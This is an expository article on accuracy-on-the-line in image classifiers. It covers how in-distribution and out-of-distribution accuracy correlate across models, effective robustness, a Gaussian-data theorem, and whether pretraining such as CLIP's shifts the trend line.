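# Does accuracy-on-the-line come from the datasets or from the models sampled?

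## What is accuracy-on-the-line, and what could it be a property of?

Accuracy-on-the-line is a pattern in how image classifiers and some other machine-learning models perform when the data change. Researchers measure the accuracy of many trained models on two test sets, one from the same source as the training data and one from a different source, and plot the two accuracies against each other on rescaled axes. The points often fall close to a straight line, so a model's accuracy on the first test set closely predicts its accuracy on the second. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, describe the correlation as often strong across network designs and training settings.

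Researchers disagree about what the line is a property of. It could come from the two sets of test images, the training data, or only the particular models plotted. The answer affects how engineers should choose a classifier for new conditions. If every usable model sits on one rising line, they can pick the one with the best score on the familiar test set. But an engineer who does this could reject the best candidate if the line comes from a narrow choice of models.

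### Two test sets and a scatter plot

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 classes in its standard version. For a model trained on ImageNet, accuracy on held-out ImageNet images is in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In general, ID accuracy is accuracy on the distribution that the reference test set represents, which is usually the training distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set from a different distribution.

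The shift can be slight, as in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, where Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They collected new photographs from the original source, the image-hosting site Flickr, choosing ones uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers marked which photographs showed a given class, and the team recorded the fraction of workers who selected each image. They then sampled ten images per class so that these fractions matched those of the original set. The new test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images.

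Models lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test set. Sampling chance would account for about one point either way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites tests in which people did about equally well on both sets, so bad labels are an unlikely cause too. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed. The table shows five of the models that Recht and colleagues tested, ranging from Fisher vectors, a method older than deep networks, to PNASNet, one of the best networks of 2018. The last two columns give the same accuracies on the probit scale.

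| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet, probit | ImageNet-V2, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | −0.38 | −0.70 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The probit scale transforms an accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The logit scale, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, has a similar effect. Accuracy is bounded between 0% and 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies can hold only over part of that range. For example, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to raw ImageNet accuracies predicts about 19%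 for Fisher vectors on ImageNet-V2, which is five points too low. A probit line through only AlexNet and PNASNet predicts the accuracy of Fisher vectors to within about a point, and those of VGG-19 and ResNet-152 to within half a point.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) set out the procedure that later studies follow and applied it to thousands of models. A researcher trains a set of models on data from one distribution, varying their design and training, and scores each on an ID and an OOD test set. Each model is one point on a scatter plot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical, both on a probit or logit scale. The trend line is a least-squares fit to these points.

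### Slope, intercept, R² and effective robustness

On the probit scale the trend line has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + b.$$

The slope $a$ is the gain in rescaled OOD accuracy for each unit of rescaled ID accuracy. The intercept $b$ is the rescaled OOD accuracy of a model that gets half the ID images right.

In an invented example, the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3 on the probit scale. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.85, which converts back to about 80% OOD accuracy. For a model with 75% ID accuracy, the probit value is 0.67, and the same calculation gives 0.31, or about 62% OOD accuracy. The models differ by 15 percentage points in ID accuracy and 18 in OOD accuracy, although the slope is below 1, because the OOD scores are closer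 to 50%, where a probit unit corresponds to more percentage points.

How tightly the points hug the line is the business of R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. With $y_i$ for the rescaled OOD accuracy of model $i$, $\hat y_i$ for the line's prediction and $\bar y$ for the average over the models,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

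A value of 1 means that every point lies on the line. For the ordinary ImageNet models of Taori and colleagues, the value rounded to 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and was 0.83 on a test set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's less well.

The line also serves as a yardstick. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model is ahead on the shifted test by a single point, but it began ten points ahead and lost fourteen. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

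$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)),$$

where $\beta$ turns an ID accuracy into the OOD accuracy that the trend line predicts. In the invented example, a model with 75% ID and 70% OOD accuracy beats its predicted 62% by 8 points, so its effective robustness is about 8 points. That would be a lot on ImageNet-V2, where the largest value that Taori and colleagues single out among their more accurate models is 2.1.

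A model's effective robustness depends on which baseline models the researcher fits the line to. Taori and colleagues used 78 "standard" models, trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and without any special method for robustness.

Controlling for ID accuracy can change the conclusion about a design choice. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under gradually stronger disturbances, finds that larger models have higher OOD accuracy. Within one family of networks, however, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy became negative (−0.36) after controlling for ID accuracy. The larger networks did better under shift because they had higher ID accuracy, and their extra parameters gave no further benefit.

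### Where the points come from

A scatter plot of this kind can include very different models. A model's architecture is the layout of its computation, such as the number of layers in a network and how they connect. Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. In ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average loss, a measure of error, over the training examples. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random but fixed by a number called the random seed, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce two different models. A researcher may also save the weights partway through a run and plot each saved state, called a checkpoint, as a separate point.

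Many models are pretrained, which means they learn from other data, often a much larger and more varied collection, before any training or testing on the task. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the task's own training set. In zero-shot use, the model is tested without any training on that set. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with captions, can classify photographs zero-shot when a user supplies the class names as text.

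Pretraining makes the term "in-distribution" (ID) ambiguous, since a zero-shot model may never have trained on the distribution it refers to. Miller and colleagues kept using the term for the task's own training distribution. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that choosing a different ID test set can reverse which group of models looks more robust.

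### What a plot depends on

Three choices go into any such plot: the pair of test sets, the models and the rescaling. Miller and colleagues built all of them into a definition. A pair of distributions $D$ and $D'$ has the "correlation property" for a family of models $\mathcal{M}$ and a transform $\gamma$, to within a tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$\left|\gamma(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)\right| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{M}.$$

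In 2021 they conjectured that the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 has this property to within one percentage point for models trained with ERM on ImageNet alone, where the transform is a straight line on probit axes. So even this strong claim for a universal line covers only a specified family of models.

Accuracy-on-the-line cannot be a property of all models, because anyone can build an exception. Suppose the model from the invented example, with 90% ID and 80% OOD accuracy, is changed so that a coin toss decides for each image whether to use its answer or a random guess among 1,000 classes. Accuracy falls to about 45% ID and 40% OOD. The trend line predicts only 34% OOD at that ID accuracy, so the new classifier has about six points of effective robustness, although it has no practical use. Varying the share of random guesses traces a straight line on the raw scale but a curve on the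 probit scale, so whether models fall "on the line" also depends on the scale. Miller and colleagues, who describe this construction, knew of no other model that broke the property by much on these shifts. They thought it plausible that the property holds for all "useful" models but could not make that conjecture precise.

The choice of test images matters at least as much. Recht and colleagues also built a test set from the images in the same Flickr pool that workers had selected most often. Average accuracy on it was about 14 points higher than on ImageNet-V2, and slightly higher than on the original ImageNet test. The models' accuracies still followed a line, but the line was in a different place.

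### Three readings of the line

One reading makes the line a property of the two datasets. Recht and colleagues sketched a simple model of how that could work, though they warned against taking it as the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty and every classifier $j$ has a single skill level $s_j$; the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(\text{skill} - \text{difficulty})$. If the difficulties in test set $k$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, the probit accuracy of classifier $j$ on that set is $(s_j-\mu_k)/\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+1}$. Eliminating the skill from the expressions for the two test sets leaves a straight line with

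$$a = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

On this reading, the slope and intercept depend only on the images. A negative intercept means the shifted set is harder on average, and a slope below 1 means its difficulties are more spread out. A new model should therefore fall on the existing line regardless of its design or training data, while a new test set may produce a different line or no line at all.

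A recent argument that accuracy-on-the-line comes from the datasets concerns spurious features, which predict the label in the training distribution but, in the shifted one, either don't predict it or predict it in the opposite direction. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still showed the line, and they conclude that these datasets lack the harmful shifts they were meant to contain.

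The difficulty-and-skill model, however, derives its result from assumptions about the classifiers, namely that a single number describes each one and that the same images are hard for all of them. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) base their explanation on a similar assumption, that two models agree in their predictions more often than their accuracies alone would imply. If two classifiers each get 90% of images right and their errors are independent, both are right on 81%. If both are right on 87%, they share many of their mistakes. Models whose errors were unrelated might not fall on a line, even on the same pair of test sets.

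On a second reading, the line is a property of the training data the models share. Networks that learned from the same photographs may pick up much the same cues, whatever their architecture, and so make similar errors. Miller and colleagues analysed a simplified case with Gaussian data, in which a near-linear trend follows as long as the classifier is independent of the direction in which the data shift. Pretraining on other data can give a model information about that direction and lift it above the line. On this reading, changing the architecture, the seed or the size of the sample drawn from the same source should move a model along its line. Training on data from a different source should move the line itself, so a plot that mixes sources should show several lines.

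Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue for a third reading, that the clean rising line comes in large part from a narrow choice of models. Mathematically, the line does not have to rise. Suppose that cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the training distribution, and that the shifted test set swaps the backgrounds. The more a classifier relies on the background, the better its ID accuracy and the worse its OOD accuracy, so models that differ mainly in this reliance form a falling line. Other plots show a vertical band, where models with equal ID accuracy differ widely under shift, a flat band, where all models fail under shift, or no trend at all. Teney and colleagues argue that testing many architectures does not guarantee variety, since networks of different design can share the same bias towards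 simple features. If they are right, some of the reported lines should break up or reverse when researchers sample models more widely, across training lengths and across methods that push models towards different features.

These readings can each be partly true. The test sets may determine whether a spurious feature can do harm at all, while the training data and the recipe determine how many of the plotted models rely on it. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports results that fit this mixture for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Models with similar ID accuracy but different training settings performed very differently on data with new classes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ID accuracy was the best predictor of performance, though not always a reliable one.

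A single plot with a high R² is compatible with all three readings, because the test sets, the training data and the selection of models are all fixed within it. Telling the readings apart requires experiments that change one of these and hold the others fixed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for the test set in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They kept the models and their ID scores fixed, searched the OOD examples, and found subsets on which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

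## How well does one line hold when the models vary?

The first of these lines came out of a concern that researchers had overused one test set. They had compared classifiers on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years, so the winning designs might have suited only those images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set of about 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They matched the mix of search keywords behind each class and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

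Widely used networks fell from about 93% accuracy on the old images to 85% on the new ones. But the ranking of the 30 models barely changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with about 1.6 points on the new ones. If the models had overfit to the old test set, later models would have gained less and less on the new images. One of the models used random features, an older method that trains only a linear classifier on fixed, random image filters. The fitted line predicts 73.2% for it on the new images, and it scored 73.1%.

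A year later Recht and colleagues reported raw slopes of 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Most of that difference comes from the raw scale. On the probit scale, a line through the weakest and strongest models in their summary has a slope of about 1.0 for both datasets. On each dataset, the new images lowered every model's accuracy by nearly the same amount, about 0.45 probit units on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on ImageNet. In the difficulty-and-skill model, this pattern means that the new images are harder but have about the same spread of difficulty.

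### Three thousand models

In 2021 Miller and colleagues tested how far the regularity extends, using more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations, counting checkpoints. The older methods work directly on pixel values. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training images, and a kernel machine combines an image's similarities to many training examples. The newer models include convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, and transformers, which learn how much each patch of an image should draw on the others. The table lists the main pairs of test sets on which they found a line.

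| Training data | Shifted test set | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | New images from the same source | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | The same, with other annotators | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Images from ImageNet, nine shared classes | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C fog | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
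| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | New images from the same source | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS, later years | Newer satellite images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, new textures | Rendered objects on other surfaces | 39 | 0.975 |

The pattern also holds on the satellite task, FMoW-WILDS, which is not a copy of a famous benchmark. Models learn to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use from images taken between 2002 and 2013. The OOD score is their accuracy on images taken between 2016 and 2018 in the region of the world where they do worst, usually Africa.

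Earlier theory gave no reason to expect such precision. Its guarantees have the form

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D,D'),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two distributions. A bound like this confines the points to a band around the diagonal, on which the two accuracies are equal, and allows any pattern inside the band. The observed points lie well below the diagonal and still fall close to a line.

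Miller and colleagues then changed one aspect of training at a time. They used ridge regression (a linear method), random features, and ResNets (a common family of convolutional networks), which have low, middling and high accuracy on CIFAR-10, respectively. First they varied the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. The ResNets had 18 to 101 layers and learning rates (the size of each training step) from 0.00001 to 10, and the random-feature models had 1 to 16,384 features. Next they varied training duration by testing ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data. Finally, they trained all three kinds of model on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

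Longer training, more data or better settings moved models along the CIFAR-10.2 line from the main experiment, with an R² of 0.99 for each intervention. So at equal ID accuracy, a ResNet early in its training, a ResNet trained on few images and a well-tuned older method have about the same OOD accuracy. The same was true for CINIC-10, artificial fog and the satellite images.

This is the best evidence that the line comes from the datasets. The failures in the same study also fit that view. Similar collections of models gave scattered points on tissue slides from a new hospital and on some kinds of image noise, so whether there is a line at all can depend on the test set. Other results are less consistent. When Miller and colleagues added random forests, nearest neighbours and a linear model to the ImageNet plots, these weak classifiers fell near the networks' line on ImageNet-V2, but the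 line predicted their accuracy less well on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual poses and settings.

### Robustness methods and larger training sets

Most of these models came from ordinary training that wasn't aimed at robustness. Taori and colleagues had tried a harder test in 2020, with about 200 ImageNet models in three groups. The 78 standard models set the baseline. Another 86 had a robustness intervention, a change to the training or architecture meant to help under shift. Some of these used adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, and others used data augmentation, which adds modified copies of the training images. The last 30 models had learned from far more data than the ImageNet training set.

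The interventions gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or on ObjectNet, where the standard models also follow a line closely (R² of 0.95). Many of them did work on the artificial disturbances they were designed for, but effective robustness to such disturbances was hardly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

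Models trained on extra data did somewhat better. Among the more accurate models, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. Yet a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's internal JFT-300M dataset was slightly below the line, at −0.23. The amount of data was evidently not the main factor. Taori and colleagues also trained models on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet images, and on 125, 250 or 500 of the 1,000 classes. This lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

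All these judgments are relative to a line fitted to the 78 standard models. For example, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), another network trained on JFT-300M, lost 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The baseline predicts a loss of 8.6 points at its ID accuracy, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. A line fitted to all the models would have been closer to those trained on more data, and part of that 1.1 would have disappeared. Fitting the line to the standard models is sensible, because including the treated models would partly hide the effect of the treatment. But a score of zero then means only that a model is as robust as the trend among those 78 networks predicts.

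A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily useful, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention brings to a given model. One of their tests used short runs of nearly identical video frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. On one such test set, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But for ResNet-50 models the average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so the same networks without adversarial training were on average more accurate on the shifted test. Adversarial training also lowers ID accuracy, so the line predicts even lower OOD accuracy than these models achieve.

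On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the models trained with robustness interventions were far above the line. A model trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, had 11.2 points of effective robustness. One adversarially trained model had 22.7 points, and its relative robustness was 5.7, meaning its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 5.7 points higher than without the intervention. Whether the treated and untreated models share a line therefore depends on the test set, since they nearly do on ImageNet-V2 but don't on ImageNet-R.

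The finding on extra data was soon out of date. In 2021 Miller and colleagues added two zero-shot CLIP models to the same plots, and both lay well above the line on every natural ImageNet shift they tested.

### A theorem about when a line appears

The theorem that Miller and colleagues proved for Gaussian data makes the conditions for a line exact. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, much as an image is a list of pixel values. In the training distribution, the examples of class $y$ scatter around the centre $y\mu$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shifted distribution has a new centre and a new noise level,

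$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \kappa\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

The factor $\alpha$ rescales the original separation between the classes, and $\gamma$ rescales the noise. (Both are unrelated to the tolerance and the transform in the correlation property.) The shift moves the class centres by $\kappa$ along $\Delta$, a random unit vector.

A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts $+1$ when $\theta^\top x$ is positive and $-1$ when it is negative, so it is right whenever $y\,\theta^\top x > 0$. In the training distribution, $y\,\theta^\top x$ is normally distributed with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$. The probability that it is positive gives the ID accuracy, which on the probit scale is

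$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

The same calculation with $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ gives the OOD accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\theta^\top(\alpha\mu+\kappa\Delta)}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

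The first term on the right is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term is a classifier's departure from that line, and it depends on how far its weights point in the direction of the shift. If $\theta$ is independent of $\Delta$, the two are almost perpendicular when $d$ is large, because unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions nearly always are. The last fraction is then typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. More exactly, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

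$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})\right| \le \frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Miller and colleagues ran their simulation in 100,000 dimensions, with $\alpha=0.7$, $\kappa=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\sigma\approx0.032$. These values give a slope of 0.7, so a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have about 82% OOD accuracy. A typical departure from the line is 0.05 probit units, or a little over one percentage point for that classifier. With the same constants but only 1,000 dimensions, a typical departure would be 0.5 units, which would put the classifier's OOD accuracy at 65% or 92%, and the plot would show no useful line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also followed the line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

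The slope in this theorem depends only on the two distributions, but how closely the points follow the line also depends on the models. Any classifier trained only on the training samples satisfies the independence condition, because $\Delta$ is random and those samples carry no information about it. A classifier also trained on data related to the shifted distribution can violate the condition. In a simulation, Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 such examples to the training data. OOD accuracy rose, ID accuracy fell, and the models formed roughly a separate line for each amount of extra data.

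The condition can also fail when someone builds the test set with knowledge of the models. In another simulation, the team pointed $\Delta$ against the weights of one classifier, and the linear relationship failed, most of all for that classifier. ImageNet-A is a real test set of this kind, because its makers kept only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the plot at that network's ID accuracy. Models below that accuracy score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above it each additional point on ImageNet corresponds to at least eight on ImageNet-A.

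Real shifts are not random draws, so for photographs the independence of $\theta$ and $\Delta$ is an assumption about how the shift relates to what the models learn. In the example of cows on grass and camels on sand, swapping the backgrounds moves the data along a direction that is useful to every classifier trained on the original photographs. Independence can therefore fail even when the shift was chosen without looking at the models.

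The theorem also requires the noise to keep the same shape under the shift. If the original noise is stronger in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in every direction, the ratio of the two probit accuracies varies with $\theta$. Classifiers trained on the same data then no longer fall on one line. A training choice such as stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, can then improve OOD accuracy at a given ID accuracy.

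### What the models had in common

The models that Miller and colleagues trained differed in almost everything except their training distribution. A random subset of CIFAR-10 has the same distribution as the full set, and a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the same training images as a ResNet. Such models should share a line whether the line comes from the test sets or from the common training data, so varying architecture, training duration and sample size cannot show which explanation is right.

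The 2021 conjecture falls within this limit because it covers only models trained by ERM on the task's own data. When the early studies varied the source of the data, the results were mixed. ImageNet models that Miller and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images stayed on the old line. Those fine-tuned on wildlife photographs formed a different line, as did ImageNet models used zero-shot on CIFAR-10.

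The models may also have been trained in similar ways. In 2019, Recht and colleagues suggested that standard practice might produce only a small range of truly different models, which could explain why years of tuning had not led to overfitting. Nearly all deep networks come from similar step-by-step training on a fixed dataset, and researchers discard settings that fail to reach high training accuracy. The convolutional networks in Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment did make many of the same errors. The older methods in the 2021 study weaken the objection that the models were too similar, because a kernel machine is designed very differently from a ResNet, but they don't remove it, because they are also designed to predict the training labels as well as possible. No one in these experiments deliberately trained a set of models to rely on different features at the same ID accuracy.

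### A test across a century of portraits

More recently, in *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested different architectures on data that changes over time. They used 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013, labelled by sex. They trained 12 networks from scratch, using three sizes of each of four designs: convolutional networks, ResNets, vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks whose design doesn't account for which pixels are close together. They also took nine networks pretrained on other images, froze their weights and trained only a linear classifier on top. For each cutoff year, they trained every model on the portraits up to that year. A model's ID score is its accuracy on unused portraits from the cutoff year, and its future score is its average accuracy on all later years.

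Holzinger and Colletti conclude that ID accuracy neither guarantees nor predicts robustness over time. They use "robustness" to mean a small drop in accuracy, so their conclusion doesn't refute accuracy-on-the-line. Averaged over all cutoff years, the two best convolutional networks fell by almost 14 points, from nearly 93% to about 79%, while the smallest perceptron fell by only 7 points, from 69% to 62%. The convolutional networks were still far more accurate than the perceptron on future portraits, despite their larger drop.

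The study fits no trend line, but its published averages are enough to fit one. Across the 21 models, a straight line accounts for about 99% of the variation in future accuracy on the raw scale, and nearly as much on the probit scale. Each additional point of ID accuracy comes with about 0.77 points of future accuracy, so the drop from ID to future accuracy grows as models improve. On average, then, the experiment agrees with the earlier ones, and even the frozen pretrained networks lie near the line. On the most distant years, however, all the models approach the 50% accuracy of guessing, and their ranking no longer holds.

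The relationship is looser at single cutoffs than in the averages. For models trained on portraits up to 1944, the R² on the probit scale is about 0.85. The largest perceptron had 87.9% ID accuracy and 74.6% accuracy on later years, while the medium-sized vision transformer had 92.6% and 71.4%. Both were trained on the same portraits, so a difference in training data cannot explain why the transformer did worse on later years despite its higher ID accuracy. Some of the scatter is probably noise, since an average year leaves only about 110 portraits for the ID test. But the vision transformers and most of the frozen networks fall on the same side of the line. At around 94% ID accuracy, the frozen CLIP network reached 69.9% on later years, while the medium-sized perceptron, trained only on yearbook portraits, reached 77.6%.

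## Do models with different pretraining data fall on separate lines?

Sometimes they do, and the clearest early example comes from wildlife photographs. The iWildCam-WILDS dataset contains pictures from camera traps, which are automatic cameras that researchers leave in the wild, and a model has to name the animal species in each picture, if there is one. The ID test pictures come from the same cameras as the training set, while the OOD pictures come from other cameras, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared 66 models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the wildlife pictures with 63 models trained from random initial weights on the wildlife pictures alone.

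At equal ID performance, the pretrained models did better on the new cameras than the models trained from scratch, and each group had its own line. The R² was 0.881 for the pretrained models and 0.536 for the models trained from scratch, so the line for the latter explains only about half of the variation among them. For the pretrained models, the relationship between ID and OOD performance also changed with weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training.

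ImageNet pretraining had no such effect on CIFAR-10.2 or the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS. The fine-tuned models beat the models trained from scratch on both test sets, but they stayed on the same line, further up. Miller and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that ImageNet pretraining may help a network cope with new camera positions because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints. Satellite images are always taken from directly above, so this tolerance would help little there.

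Zero-shot models also fell on a separate line on CIFAR-10, closer to the diagonal. All ten CIFAR-10 classes have counterparts in ImageNet, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet models on resized CIFAR-10 images, restricting the answers to the relevant classes, without training the models on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10. But the line was still below the diagonal, which suggests that the new images are also harder for current models. Models trained on both CIFAR-10 and other data, for example by fitting a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, generally stayed closer to the common line than the zero-shot models did.

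### CLIP and its apparent robustness

The largest departures from the ImageNet line came from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with captions from the web. The contrastive training objective makes the numbers for an image and its caption more similar and those for mismatched pairs less similar. In zero-shot use, CLIP picks the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a dog", has numbers closest to the image's.

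Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven datasets with natural shifts from ImageNet, including ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. An ordinary ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy under shift by up to 75%. The best of them matched the ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet, so its advantage on the shifted datasets was almost entirely effective robustness.

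The team then fitted a linear classifier to the best model's image features, using the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years, while average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, the closest copy of ImageNet, but it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. The fitted classifier had about the same effective robustness as the best earlier ImageNet models. So one pretrained network can be far above the ImageNet line or close to it, depending on whether its last layer has learned from ImageNet. (Fine-tuning the whole network can also reduce effective robustness.)

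Some of CLIP's advantage came from how it takes class names. One video test set has a "person" class, which ImageNet lacks, so a standard ImageNet model can only be scored on it by pooling its outputs for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Writing class names to suit each test set added five points to CLIP's average effective robustness, mostly through large gains on a few sets.

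Radford and colleagues warned that their results did not identify the cause, because CLIP differed from the ImageNet models in the size and variety of its training data, in learning from language and in its zero-shot use. One of their examples suggests that the data matters. Zero-shot CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which was lower than a simple linear method on raw pixels. They found almost no images resembling those digits in the pretraining data.

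### Which part of CLIP's training raises the line?

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the captions used at test time and the contrastive objective.

To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They trained one set of models on the images and captions using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same lines under most shifts, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network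 of OpenAI's model, already trained on 400 million captions, improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

These models were weak, though. The best one trained on captions alone got 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on the sketches, and two different lines would be hard to tell apart at such low accuracies. A second experiment avoids part of this problem by starting from data that do raise the line. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million Flickr images with captions, are more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the YFCC images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered copies of the same image. They used a text search, with no language model, to find the 1.7 million YFCC images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, and fine-tuned the network on them as an ordinary classifier.

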